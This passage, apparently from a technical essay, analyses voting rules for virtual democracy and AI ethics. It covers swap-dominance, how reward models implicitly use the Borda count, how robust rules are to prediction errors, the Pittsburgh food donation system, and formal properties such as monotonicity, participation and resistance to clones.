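This is never below 1, whatever utilities the other alternatives have. Summing over all the combinations of utilities that produce a given ranking shows that each ranking with *a* above *b* is at least as probable as the same ranking with *a* and *b* swapped.

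The second part shows that if *a* swap-dominates *b*, then *a* wins whenever *b* does. Suppose instead that *b* wins and *a* loses.

1. For each ranking with *a* above *b*, find how much more weight it has than its exchanged version. In that surplus, move *b* up to just below *a*. By monotonicity, *b* still wins and *a* still loses.
2. In the same surplus, move *a* down to where *b* used to be. A loser that moves down cannot become a winner, so *a* still loses.
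3. The surplus now belongs to the exchanged rankings, so the new profile is the old one with the names *a* and *b* exchanged. By neutrality *a* must now win, because *b* won before. This contradicts step 2.

The alternative with the highest mode utility swap-dominates all the others. Some alternative has to win, so this one does, though it may tie with others. The theorem guarantees nothing stronger, because even a useless rule that always declares a tie among all the alternatives meets the three conditions.

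Instant run-off is not monotonic, meaning that extra support can sometimes make a winner lose, but it still picks the same alternative from these models. The alternative with the highest mode utility swap-dominates the others, so it has at least as many first places as any of them. This still holds after other alternatives are eliminated, so it is never behind in any round.

### When an option disappears

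The available options can change between decisions, since a self-driving car faces a different set each time and a food pantry may close for the day. It would be odd if removing a losing option changed which of the others won. Noothigattu and colleagues call a rule stable, for a given permutation process, if whenever some options are removed and at least one winner is still available, the new winners are exactly the old winners that remain.

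Borda and Copeland are provably stable when the votes come from a Thurstone–Mosteller or Plackett–Luce model. Both rules then pick exactly the alternatives with the highest mode utility, and an alternative's mode utility does not depend on which other alternatives are available.

With other votes, stability can fail. Suppose that half the voters rank five alternatives *x*, *u*, *v*, *y*, *w* and the other half rank them *y*, *w*, *x*, *u*, *v*. For one voter from each half, the Borda scores are 6 for *x*, 5 for *y*, 4 for *u*, 3 for *w* and 2 for *v*, so *x* wins. If *u* and *v* are no longer available, the rankings become *x*, *y*, *w* and *y*, *w*, *x*, and *y* wins with 3 points to 2 for *x* and 1 for *w*. Copeland also switches from *x* to *y*. On the eleven votes, Borda switches from *b* to *a* if *c* withdraws.

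Plurality can be unstable even when swap-dominance puts all the alternatives in order. In one such profile, 35% of voters rank *a* > *b* > *c*, 35% rank *b* > *a* > *c*, and the remaining 30% split equally among *c* > *a* > *b*, *a* > *c* > *b*, and *b* > *c* > *a*. *a* swap-dominates *b*, and *b* swap-dominates *c*, but *a* and *b* tie with 45% of first places each. If *c* withdraws, *a* wins alone with 55%. This failure is mild because the withdrawal only breaks a tie.

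### Agreement inside each family of rules

Swap-dominance is so demanding that real votes will often lack it. Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, replaced it with two weaker relations:

- *a* majority-dominates *b* if at least as many voters prefer *a* to *b* as prefer *b* to *a*.
- *a* position-dominates *b* if at least as many voters rank *a* first, at least as many rank it in the top two, and so on down the ranking.

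Swap-dominance implies both majority-dominance and position-dominance, but neither of those implies the other. Majority-dominance can form cycles, while position-dominance cannot but may leave two alternatives unranked, as when one has both more first places and more last places than the other.

If majority preferences contain no cycles, Kemeny, minimax and six other Condorcet rules all pick the alternatives that beat or tie with every other one. If position-dominance puts the alternatives in order, every scoring rule includes the top one among its winners. Scoring rules that give strictly fewer points for each lower place pick only the top alternative and any that tie with it in every position.

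These results explain why the seven rules in the earlier table disagreed about the eleven votes, an example that Fioravanti and colleagues credit to Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah. The majority order is *a*, *b*, *c*. The position order is *b*, *a*, *c*, because *b* is first on five ballots and in the top two on nine, compared with four and eight for *a*. The Condorcet rules therefore choose *a*, while the scoring rules choose *b*. A designer who compared only Copeland, minimax and Kemeny would see all three agree and might wrongly conclude that the choice of rule did not matter.

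The two orders coincide when voters' utilities are drawn independently from distributions that are of the same standard type, such as normal, Poisson, gamma or binomial, and differ in only one parameter. Fioravanti and colleagues regard this as good news for designers, who can then justify a decision by citing the attractive properties of all the rules that would have made it. That justification depends on how well the model describes the voters. If the real voters are split like the eleven, a model of this type leaves out the split, so the agreement among the rules reflects the model rather than the voters.

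### What the Moral Machine test measured

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the summary model on 3,000 cases built from the Moral Machine's features. For each case, they compared the summary model's choice with a benchmark that kept the voters separate. They computed the benchmark by repeatedly drawing a voter at random and a ranking from that voter's model, then applying the Borda count to all the rankings drawn. This estimates the result of Borda on the mean profile, the average of the profiles implied by all 1.3 million models.

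The two choices matched in 98.2% of cases with two alternatives, falling gradually to 95.1% with ten. In simulations with invented voters and five alternatives, the match rate rose to 93.9% as the number of voters grew.

These figures measure how much averaging the models changes the result of Borda, not how often different rules agree, because the test applied no other rule to the mean profile. With two alternatives the rules cannot disagree, so the 1.8% of mismatches must come from the averaging or from sampling error in close cases. With ten alternatives, Copeland or plurality might have differed from Borda often or rarely. Applying several rules to the summary model would not have shown how often they differ on the mean profile, because the theorem guarantees that they agree on the summary model.

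The benchmark also takes each voter's model as correct, although 14 answers may be too few to predict a person's votes well.

### Averaging is a voting rule

Averaging can overrule a majority, so it is more than a technical step, even though the match rate is high. Suppose three voters care about a single feature, and option *x* has one more unit of it than option *z*. Two voters have a coefficient of 1, and the third has a coefficient of −3.

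| | Coefficient | Probability of preferring *x* |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 84.1% |
| Voter 2 | 1 | 84.1% |
| Voter 3 | −3 | 0.1% |
| Mean of the three probabilities | | 56.1% |
| Summary model | −1/3 | 36.9% |

Two of the three voters probably prefer *x*, and the mean probability of preferring *x* is about 0.56. All seven rules pick *x* when applied to the mean profile. However, the average coefficient is −1/3, so every rule picks *z* when applied to the summary model.

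Noothigattu and colleagues wanted a summary model whose profile was as close as possible to the mean profile, but they found no straightforward way to compute one. They instead looked for the model whose utilities were closest to the voters' average utilities, and proved that averaging the coefficients produces it. The resulting model describes an imaginary person with average tastes, who may vote differently from most people when people disagree.

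Averaging amounts to range voting with the fitted utilities as scores, which are 1, 1 and −3 for *x* relative to *z*. Someone who thinks strong preferences should count for more can defend choosing *z*, because the third voter would lose more under *x* than the other two would gain combined. But the coefficients, like the scores in the Pittsburgh models, are a poor guide to how much people care. The third voter may be applying a rigid rule to something that matters little to him.

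The problem is worse when voters answer few questions. With 14 answers and 23 features, a model can often match all of a voter's answers. Making all the coefficients larger then always improves the fit, so they grow without limit unless the software restrains them. This restraint, which a programmer may have chosen for purely numerical reasons, helps determine how much influence each voter has.

One remedy is to rescale every voter's coefficients to the same size. In the example they become 1, 1 and −1, the average is 1/3, and *x* wins. But rescaling discards real differences in how much people care, and a minority with opposite tastes will lose repeatedly.

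The designer could also summarise the voters with a few models instead of one, an option that Noothigattu and colleagues leave open. Such a mixture can preserve disagreement among the voters. Four models that each produce one ranking almost every time, with weights of 4/11, 2/11, 3/11 and 2/11, would reproduce the eleven votes nearly exactly. The agreement theorem would no longer apply, and the designer would again have to choose between *a* and *b*. The single summary model therefore makes the choice of rule irrelevant by removing the information that leads the rules to different results.

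The main reason to use a single summary is speed, which matters a great deal when a car's brakes have failed. Speed matters much less for food donations, where there were only a few dozen voters and a decision could wait a few seconds. The Pittsburgh system kept its voters' models separate, so using the Borda count rather than another rule could change its recommendations.

### How reward models count Borda points

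Developers of language models make a similar merger when they train a single reward model on comparisons from many people. The usual method gives each response *y* a score *r*(*y*) and assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers *y* to *z* is

σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*))

Training selects the scores that make the recorded answers most probable. This treats disagreement as noise around a shared standard. If people's standards differ, training combines them by the Borda count, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

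Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. A response's Borda score is the proportion of comparisons it wins, on average, against a randomly drawn rival. At the best fit, no small change to a response's score can improve the fit any further. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the average win rate implied by the model must equal the actual one:

Borda(*y*) = average over rivals *z* of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))

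The right-hand side rises whenever *r*(*y*) rises, so a response with a higher Borda score also has a higher *r*, and the two scores rank responses in the same order. Ernst Zermelo published the equation in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments.

If people compare each pair equally often, fitting the model to the eleven votes gives scores of about 0.64 for *a*, 0.89 for *b* and 0 for *c*.

| Preference | Actual share of voters | Share implied by the fitted model |
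|---|---|---|
| *a* over *b* | 55% | 44% |
| *a* over *c* | 55% | 65% |
| *b* over *c* | 82% | 71% |

The model reproduces each alternative's average win rate but not the individual contests. In the original answers, *a* beats *b* by 6 to 5, but in the model *b* beats *a* with a 56% majority. Applying Copeland to the fitted model will not make *a* the winner, because *b* beats both of its rivals there. To select *a*, the designer would have to apply Copeland to the original answers.

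The result also depends on which other responses are included. In the example, *b* keeps a higher average win rate than *a* only if *c* makes up more than a seventh of the responses drawn for comparison. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues warn that adding near-copies of one response can change the scores of the others. Adding ten rewordings of *c* would help *b* even if nobody's opinion changed.

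Whether Borda is a good way to combine people's judgements depends on what the designer wants. Borda tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some people love and others hate. It may also neglect a small group with a great deal at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. If including the information makes 80% of users worse off by one unit each and the other 20% better off by ten units each, the average gain is 1.2 units, but users still prefer leaving it out by 80 to 20.

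The fitted order matches the order of average benefit if the differences between people act like random noise affecting all responses in the same way. It may not match when a difference such as income affects some responses much more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method that always gives the same scores for the same data can recover the order of average benefit in every case from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

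Real reward models are less flexible than the proof requires. They compute scores from shared features, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that a linear reward model can score one response above another that everyone prefers. No standard voting rule does this, so an actual reward model may do worse than the Borda count it approximates.

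### Counting the disagreements

A designer can test whether the choice of rule changes the decision by applying several rules to the individual votes, before any averaging or pooling. This requires a sample of cases like those the system will face, and a ranking from each voter, or each voter's model, in every case. The designer then records the winner under instant run-off, a Condorcet rule and at least two scoring rules, breaking ties the same way each time, and counts the cases in which the winners differ. If the system will use a summary model, the comparison should also include that model's choice.

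With three alternatives, the designer can check many rules with a few calculations. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) notes that all scoring rules pick the same winner exactly when plurality and veto do. If that winner also beats both rivals head to head, instant run-off and every Condorcet rule pick it too. With more alternatives, the designer can use the two relations that Fioravanti and colleagues studied. An alternative that position-dominates every other one and beats each of them head to head wins under all Condorcet rules and at least ties under all scoring rules. Instant run-off still needs a separate calculation.

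Nobody can predict how many disagreements such a check will find. The same 2012 work gives a probability of only about 0.51 that all the common rules agree, assuming three alternatives, a very large number of voters, and an equal chance of every division of the voters among the six rankings. Real votes are usually less evenly spread. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) compared five rules on data that included music charts, sports results and city rankings. Each pair of rules picked the same winner in 74% to 96% of cases, with Borda and plurality agreeing least often.

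Much of that agreement arose because 86% of the elections had a Condorcet winner, which all five rules usually picked. In elections without one, agreement fell by 27 to 48 percentage points for every pair of rules except instant run-off and plurality with a run-off, which still agreed 82% of the time. The type of data also mattered a lot, since only 37% of the city-ranking elections had a Condorcet winner. These results don't show how often the rules would disagree about food donations or car crashes, so designers need to check with votes from their own setting.

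The sample must be large enough to catch rare disagreements. If the rules agree in all 300 of 300 randomly chosen cases, the designer can be about 95% confident that they disagree in no more than 1% of such cases. If the system shows a list, as the Pittsburgh software did with its top twelve organisations, the designer should compare the lists as well as the winners. In the 2022 election data, the rules agreed much less on full rankings than on winners.

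If nobody recorded who gave which answer, the designer can't reconstruct the individual votes but can still look for signs of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score, then measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the responses themselves rather than from information missing from the data. In a data set where people had judged half of the response pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for the two combined. A low share suggests that the data may mix different standards, but the designer can't tell from it which responses the other voting rules would have picked.

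Counting the disagreements also gives the designer little information about who they affect. At 100 donations a day, rules that disagree in 2% of cases would send about 730 donations a year to different places. If these are spread over many organisations, the designer could reasonably choose the rule that is easiest to explain. But if most of them involve the same few pantries, the choice of rule determines how much food those pantries get.

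## Choosing a rule when the votes are predictions

The votes in the Pittsburgh system were predictions, and some of them were wrong. Kahng and colleagues argue that this should guide the choice of rule. They call a rule robust if it is likely to give the same result on the predicted votes as on the votes people would have cast. *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (2025) covers a different case, in which the rule uses everyone's real ranking and a prediction serves only as extra information.

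### One wrong prediction

Suppose the eleven votes are predictions, and one of the four voters predicted to rank *a*, *b*, *c* really prefers *b*, *a*, *c*. In the real votes, *b* then beats *a* 6 to 5. Copeland, minimax and Kemeny pick *a* on the predictions but would pick *b* on the real votes. Borda picks *b* both times, by 14 points to 12 on the predictions and by 15 to 11 on the real votes.

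The example combines a narrow majority with a wider Borda lead, so it doesn't show that Borda is safer in general. An opposite example is just as easy to build. Suppose seven voters really rank *a*, *b*, *c*, two rank *b*, *a*, *c* and two rank *b*, *c*, *a*. Borda picks *a* by 16 to 15. If the software mistakes one of the seven for a *b*, *a*, *c* voter, Borda wrongly picks *b* by 16 to 15, while the Condorcet rules still pick *a*, which beats *b* head to head by 6 to 5. A general comparison needs some account of which errors are likely.

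### A model of the errors

Kahng and colleagues use a model that the statistician Colin Mallows published in 1957. If a voter's real ranking is *σ\**, the probability that the software predicts the ranking *σ* is

Pr(*σ*) = *φ*^*d*(*σ*, *σ\**) / *Z*

Here *d*(*σ*, *σ\**) is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter *φ* measures the noise. When *φ* is near 0, the prediction is almost always right, and when it is 1, every ranking is equally likely. If *φ* is 0.5 and the real ranking is *a*, *b*, *c*, the software predicts it correctly 38% of the time. It swaps one pair of neighbours in another 38% of cases and reverses the whole ranking in 5%.

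Most work with this model assumes a single true ranking that all the voters are trying to report. Kahng and colleagues instead assume that each voter has their own true ranking, so voters can disagree with one another, and the errors come from the software's predictions of their votes.

Two neighbours in the real ranking come out in the right order with probability 1/(1 + *φ*), and the software confuses alternatives less often the further apart they are. To estimate *φ*, Kahng and colleagues start from the accuracy of the food donation models, which they put at about 90% of comparisons. If every comparison had been between neighbours, *φ* would be 1/9, and the software would practically never confuse alternatives thirty places apart. They considered this too optimistic, so they treat the comparisons as if they were between a voter's first choice and the alternative in position *κ*. The accuracy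 *β* is then

*β* = *κ*/(1 − *φ*^*κ*) − (*κ* − 1)/(1 − *φ*^(*κ*−1))

With *κ* = 10 and *β* = 0.9, *φ* is about 0.71, and neighbours are in the right order only 58% of the time. Nobody measured *κ*, so a good score on the test questions doesn't show how well the software separates close contenders.

### Why a clear Borda lead survives

Kahng and colleagues proved that for any accuracy *β* above one half and any *ε* above 0, there is a constant *T* that makes the following true. If one alternative's Borda score is ahead of another's by at least 2*s* points per voter in the real votes, and *s* is at least *T* · *κ* log *κ*, then Borda puts the two in the right order on the predicted votes with probability at least 1 − *ε*^*n*, where *n* is the number of voters. The proof has three steps:

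1. In a single prediction, the probability that an alternative lands at least *s* places too low is at most *φ*^*s*/(1 − *φ*). The same limit applies to landing too high.
2. To lose a lead of 2*s*, either the leader's average score must fall by *s* or the rival's must rise by *s*.
3. Either change requires errors totalling *ns* places across voters whose errors are independent. Counting the ways to divide up those errors gives a probability of at most (2e · (*n* + *ns* − 1)/(*n* − 1) · *φ*^*s*/(1 − *φ*))^*n* for each change. Once the expression in the outer brackets is below 1, this shrinks exponentially as voters are added.

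The guarantee requires a large lead. At *φ* = 0.5, the limit in step 3 becomes useful only when the lead reaches about 14 places per voter. With three alternatives, the lead cannot exceed 2. The theorem is more informative for a system that ranks hundreds of food pantries, because the lead can be much larger.

Prediction errors can reverse a small lead however many people vote. Suppose 50.5% of voters rank four alternatives *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and the rest rank them *c*, *b*, *a*, *d*. Borda picks *a*, with 2.01 points per voter to 2.00 for *b*. At *φ* = 0.5, the expected scores from the predicted votes are 1.758 for *a* and 1.762 for *b*, so *b* wins in a large enough electorate. A first choice can only move down, so *a* loses more points on the ballots that rank it first than it gains on those that rank it third. With three alternatives, errors cannot reverse the expected order because they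 shrink all the expected gaps in the same proportion.

Other rules besides Borda have this kind of protection. Kahng and colleagues expect the proof to extend to any scoring rule that gives strictly fewer points for each lower place. They focused on Borda because it is practical and easy to explain.

### Why a clear majority can flip

Kahng and colleagues' negative result covers rules, such as Copeland and Kemeny, that return the majority order whenever the head-to-head contests produce one without ties or cycles. For any *φ* strictly between 0 and 1 and any number of alternatives (three or more), they constructed large profiles in which every contest has a substantial majority, yet the predicted votes almost certainly produce a different majority order.

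In one construction, slightly more than half the voters rank *x* first and *y* second, and the others rank *y* first and *x* last. The software often reverses alternatives that are next to each other in a voter's ranking but rarely reverses those at opposite ends, so *x* loses more votes to errors than *y* does.

The eleven-vote profile has the same weakness, because three of the voters who prefer *b* rank *a* last. If the eleven votes are now the real ones and *φ* is 0.5, the predictions turn out like this on average:

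| Voters | Real ranking | Chance that the prediction puts *a* above *b* | Expected votes for *a* over *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | *a*, *b*, *c* | 67% | 2.67 |
| 2 | *b*, *a*, *c* | 33% | 0.67 |
| 3 | *b*, *c*, *a* | 24% | 0.71 |
| 2 | *c*, *a*, *b* | 67% | 1.33 |
| 11 | | | 5.38 |

In an electorate of 11,000 people with the same proportions, *a* would beat *b* by 6,000 to 5,000 on the actual votes but lose by about 5,619 to 5,381 on the predicted ones. The chance that *a* keeps its majority in the predictions is under 1%. The Condorcet rules would switch to *b*, and so would instant run-off, because its final round is also between *a* and *b*. Borda would pick *b* on both sets of votes.

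Prediction errors make a head-to-head count behave more like Borda. On average, a voter who ranks *a* and *b* next to each other adds a net 0.33 of a vote to the predicted count, while a voter who ranks them at opposite ends adds 0.52. Borda already gives the second voter more weight, so the errors change its result less.

With only eleven voters, chance affects the result more than the choice of rule does. The majority for *a* remains in 47% of sets of predictions, and *b* stays ahead of *a* on Borda points in about 53%. In a large electorate, the Condorcet rules switch away from *a* only if *φ* is above about 0.21, which means that the software gets fewer than about 86% of the pairs right.

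Kahng and colleagues acknowledge that their two theorems are not directly comparable, since one is about a lead in Borda points and the other about a lead in head-to-head votes. The negative theorem shows only that bad profiles exist, not how often they arise among food donations.

### What the simulations measured

Kahng and colleagues tested Borda on simulated elections with 100 voters and 40 alternatives. They drew each voter's true ranking from a Mallows model centred on one fixed order with probability *p*, and on its reverse otherwise. They set *p* to 1, 0.7 or 0.5. They then drew many sets of predictions around the true rankings and counted how often Borda reversed each pair of alternatives. They repeated this for values of *φ* from 0.1 to 0.9.

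When *p* was 1, Borda made no mistakes for *φ* up to 0.3. For the closest pairs, the error rate was roughly 0.7% at a *φ* of 0.4, 10% at 0.5 and 50% at 0.9. When *p* was 0.5, the error rate for the closest pairs was about 40% even at a *φ* of 0.4. In every setting, errors fell quickly as the true gap in average Borda score grew.

These results support the claim that a large Borda lead is safe, but they can't show that Borda is safer than other rules, because the simulations tested only Borda. The errors also came from the same model that the theorem assumes. Each run used a single *φ* for both the errors and the spread of true opinions, so when *p* was 1, the runs with the most accurate predictions were also the ones where voters agreed most.

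### The food donation system in 2019

Lee and colleagues spent a year building the Pittsburgh system with 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. A couple who took part together counts as one volunteer. The households that eat the food had no direct vote, and staff at the recipient organisations represented them.

Participants first compared 40 to 50 pairs of randomly generated recipients. The researchers fitted a Thurstone–Mosteller model to each person's answers, as Noothigattu and colleagues had done for self-driving cars. They also tried neural networks and decision trees, but the simpler models were more accurate. Fifteen participants then wrote their own scoring rules, and 13 compared another 50 to 100 pairs to retrain their models.

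For the check, participants answered 50 new comparisons. The learned models predicted between 56% and 94% of the answers, averaging 83% over the 14 people whose results were published. The participants' own rules averaged 78%. If each participant had used the more accurate of the two, the average would have been 86%. That is lower than the 90% that Kahng and colleagues give, and about the level at which the Condorcet rules change their winner in the eleven-vote example. Ten participants chose the learned model to represent them, and five chose their own rules.

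The voters had unequal weights because participants thought that influence should depend on a person's role. On average, they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Each staff member therefore had about 15 votes in 100, while each donor had fewer than two. If everyone's model makes errors of similar size, averaging with these weights reduces the errors only about as much as averaging twelve equal voters would.

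Participants accepted Borda readily. Some liked that every organisation received a score, and four called the method democratic. But three struggled to think of an alternative, so their approval is weak evidence for Borda over other rules.

The researchers then ran the system on 1,760 donations that 412 Food Rescue handled between March and August 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers' decisions.

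| Measure | Dispatchers | Voting system |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The system spread the food more evenly and sent it to poorer areas, with slightly shorter trips. Picking recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so some of the improvement in equality comes from no longer following the dispatchers' habits. The test also used only Borda, and another rule applied to the same models might have done equally well, since most participants wanted to favour need and keep trips short.

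These results come from past records, and Lee and colleagues described a field deployment as their next step. Kahng (2021) presented the same comparison two years later in *Computational Perspectives on Democracy*. There seems to be no published account of how the system performed in daily use.

The study also gives a reason to doubt that the models' errors are independent, which the Borda theorem requires. All the learned models used the same features and added them up in the same way. Some participants rejected their models because of mistakes that come from this shared design, such as giving steadily more weight to larger organisations. If every model errs in the same direction, adding voters doesn't help, and neither does switching to Borda.

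### If there were one true ranking

Another approach to noise is to assume that the alternatives have a correct order and the voters are trying to find it. *Modal Ranking*, by Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, traces this idea to Condorcet and to a 1988 article by Peyton Young. On this view, a voting rule should return the ranking that makes the observed votes most probable, which statisticians call the maximum-likelihood estimate. The jury theorems, which are about group accuracy, also treat voters as imperfect judges of a fact.

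Under the Mallows model, the maximum-likelihood ranking is Kemeny's. The probability of all the votes together is *φ*^*D*/*Z*^*n*, where *D* is the total number of pairwise disagreements between the voters and the proposed ranking. Since *φ* is below 1, the ranking with the smallest *D* makes the votes most probable. For the eleven votes, *D* is 12 for the ranking *a*, *b*, *c* and 13 for *b*, *a*, *c*. If both rankings were equally likely beforehand, the votes make the first twice as likely as the second at *φ* = 0.5.

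The same error formula therefore favours Kemeny when there is one true ranking, but counts against it when each voter has their own. With one true ranking, every voter is more likely than not to order each pair correctly, so large majorities are reliable. When each voter has their own, the majority for *a* over *b* can consist of people who rank *a* just above *b*, and errors weaken their votes more than their opponents' votes.

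Even when there is a single truth, the best rule depends on whether the system needs a full ranking or only a winner. The probability that *b* is the best alternative is the sum of the probabilities of the rankings *b*, *a*, *c* and *b*, *c*, *a*, which have 13 and 14 disagreements. The other ranking that starts with *a* has 19. If *φ* is above about 0.64, *b* is more likely than *a* to be the best, although *a*, *b*, *c* is still the most likely ranking.

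All of this depends on knowing how voters make mistakes. Caragiannis and colleagues looked for a rule that works without that knowledge. They assumed only that voters are less likely to submit a ranking the further it is from the true one, under some measure of distance. They proved that, in a very large family of rules, only the modal ranking rule finds the true ranking under every such pattern of errors, given enough votes. This rule returns the ranking submitted most often.

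Their counterexample shows why other rules fail. The true ranking is *b*, *a*, *c*. Four ninths of voters submit that ranking, three ninths submit *a*, *b*, *c*, and two ninths submit *a*, *c*, *b*. The usual rules pick *a* because most voters put it first, even though the most common ranking correctly puts *b* first.

Modal ranking is nearly useless for food donations. With hundreds of recipients, the 23 models will probably all produce different rankings, so every ranking ties. Like instant run-off, the rule is also not monotonic. On the eleven votes, it returns *a*, *b*, *c*, which four people submitted. If the three *b*, *c*, *a* voters move *a* up to second place, five people rank *b*, *a*, *c*, and *b* wins. Caragiannis and colleagues recommend modal ranking for large crowds estimating facts, and they accept that political opinions may not reflect any underlying truth.

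### Real votes without moral truth

The same doubt applies to moral votes. If there is no correct answer to how many minutes of driving it is worth to serve a poor neighbourhood, a maximum-likelihood rule has nothing to estimate. Robustness in the sense of Kahng and colleagues avoids this objection because the truth it refers to is how a volunteer would rank today's pantries if asked. The software can get that ranking wrong whether or not the volunteer's values are correct. A robust rule will therefore reproduce the result of prejudiced votes.

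Even a person's own ranking can be hard to pin down. One staff member in the Pittsburgh study stressed travel time when she compared pairs, because the pairs reminded her of daily operations, but favoured income and poverty when she wrote general rules. She chose the learned model. An employee of a recipient organisation chose his own rules, although they matched his answers 76% of the time and the learned model matched 90%. He thought policy should come from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers, which were the basis for both percentages.

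Robustness also can't justify a rule by itself. A rule that always picked the nearest pantry would be perfectly robust, because it ignores the votes. A designer who would accept either *a* or *b* if the votes were known exactly should find the argument for Borda persuasive. A designer who believes that the majority should prevail has a reason to improve the predictions, or to ask the real voters when the predicted result is close. To find out how often that would be necessary, the designer can retrain the models on different samples of each person's answers and count how often the winner changes under each rule.

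## Comparing rules by formal properties and by welfare lost

A designer with accurate predictions still has to choose a rule. Social choice theorists usually compare rules by checking whether each one has certain desirable properties in every possible profile, or by working out how much total benefit the voters could lose because the rule uses their rankings and ignores how strongly they feel. The two approaches often favour different rules.

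### Six properties and seven rules

- **Condorcet consistency.** The rule picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.
- **Monotonicity.** A winner that moves up on some ballots still wins.
- **Participation.** Nobody gets a worse result by voting honestly than by staying away.
- **Consistency across electorates.** If two groups vote separately and have at least one winner in common, the two groups together elect exactly the winners they have in common.
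- **Independence of clones.** Clones are alternatives that every voter ranks next to each other. Adding a clone of one alternative never changes whether any of the others wins.
- **Resistance to manipulation.** The theorems of Gibbard and Satterthwaite mean that all seven rules fail this outright. The table instead gives how hard it is for one voter, who knows all the other ballots, to find a lie that helps. "Hard" means that nobody has a method that is fast in every case when there are many alternatives.

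| Rule | Condorcet | Monotonic | Participation | Consistent | Clones | Finding a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | no | yes | yes | yes | no | easy |
| Borda | no | yes | yes | yes | no | easy |
| Copeland | yes | yes | no | no | no | easy |
| Minimax | yes | yes | no | no | no | easy |
| Kemeny | yes | yes | no | only for full rankings | no | hard |
| Instant run-off | no | no | no | no | yes | hard |
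| Approval | no | yes | yes | yes | yes, if voters approve clones together | easy |

No rule for rankings can have a "yes" in every column. Peyton Young proved in 1975 that, among rules that treat all voters and all alternatives alike, essentially only scoring rules are consistent across electorates. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more alternatives, every Condorcet rule that picks a single winner violates participation in some profile. A designer who wants a Condorcet rule therefore has to give up both consistency and participation.

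Adding a second panel to the eleven voters shows how consistency fails. Suppose the second panel has six members: two rank *a*, *c*, *b*, two rank *c*, *b*, *a*, and two rank *b*, *a*, *c*. Their votes form a perfect cycle, so this panel alone produces a three-way tie under every ranking rule in the table. The first panel elects *a* under Copeland, minimax, Kemeny and instant run-off, so consistency requires *a* to win when the panels merge. But *b* now beats *a* by 9 to 8 and *c* by 11 to 6, and all four rules switch to *b*. Borda picks *b* before and after the merger, because the second panel gives each alternative six points.

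People who think a perfect cycle contains no information will see this as evidence against Condorcet rules. Defenders of these rules can reply that four of the six new voters prefer *b* to *a*, and that a majority rule should count them.

### Which properties matter for software

Participation matters even when models cast the votes and none abstains, because giving a voter more weight has the same effect as adding identical voters. The Pittsburgh participants did set different weights for different groups. Suppose the designer counts the two *c*, *a*, *b* voters as five to give them more influence. First places are now 4 for *a*, 5 for *b* and 5 for *c*. Instant run-off eliminates *a*, whose votes pass to *b*, and *b* beats *c* by 9 to 5. The extra weight has changed the winner from these voters' second choice, *a*, to their last, *b*. A designer who plans to adjust weights should be wary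 of any rule that fails participation.

Monotonicity matters when people ask for explanations. Suppose six voters rank *a*, *b*, *c*, five rank *c*, *a*, *b*, four rank *b*, *c*, *a*, and two rank *b*, *a*, *c*. Instant run-off eliminates *c*, and *a* beats *b* by 11 to 6. Suppose pantry *a* then reports a rise in local poverty, and the last two voters' models move it to first place. Instant run-off eliminates *b* instead, and *c* beats *a* by 9 to 8. The pantry has lost the food because its need grew, which staff would find difficult to defend.

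Consistency is useful when several panels or regions vote separately and someone later merges the results. Condorcet consistency is useful when the losers can see the ballots, because a majority that prefers another option to the winner will probably complain.

Manipulation is the property where software differs most from an election. On the eleven votes, small groups can profit from lying under most rules:

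- Under plurality, the two *c*, *a*, *b* voters can elect *a* by naming it first.
- Under Borda, three of the *a*, *b*, *c* voters can elect *a* by ranking *b* last, which leaves *a* with 12 points, *b* with 11 and *c* with 10.
- Under minimax or Kemeny, the two *b*, *a*, *c* voters can elect *b* by ranking *a* last.
- Under instant run-off, no group of voters can get a winner that they all prefer to *a*.

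All of these lies depend on knowing the other votes. People who train a model in advance don't know them, so the designer of a virtual democracy can give this column less weight than an election official would. The column matters more if participants can edit their own scoring rules after seeing the system's decisions.

### Near-copies of an alternative

Clones, or near-copies of an option, deserve more attention in software than in politics because a program can generate them without anyone noticing, while a political clone has to be a real person willing to stand. For example, a delivery system might list "pantry *a* at 3:00" and "pantry *a* at 3:20" as separate alternatives.

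Suppose all eleven voters rank this later delivery, *a′*, just below *a*:

| Voters | Ranking | Points for *a* | *a′* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | *a*, *a′*, *b*, *c* | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | *b*, *a*, *a′*, *c* | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | *b*, *c*, *a*, *a′* | 3 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | *c*, *a*, *a′*, *b* | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 11 | | 23 | 12 | 19 | 12 |

Before the copy appeared, *b* won the Borda count by 14 to 12. Now *a* wins by 23 to 19, although no voter has changed their ranking of *a*, *b* and *c*. The copy adds eleven points to *a*'s score, one from every voter, but only five to *b*'s. Veto also switches to *a*, because *a′* takes all of *a*'s last places.

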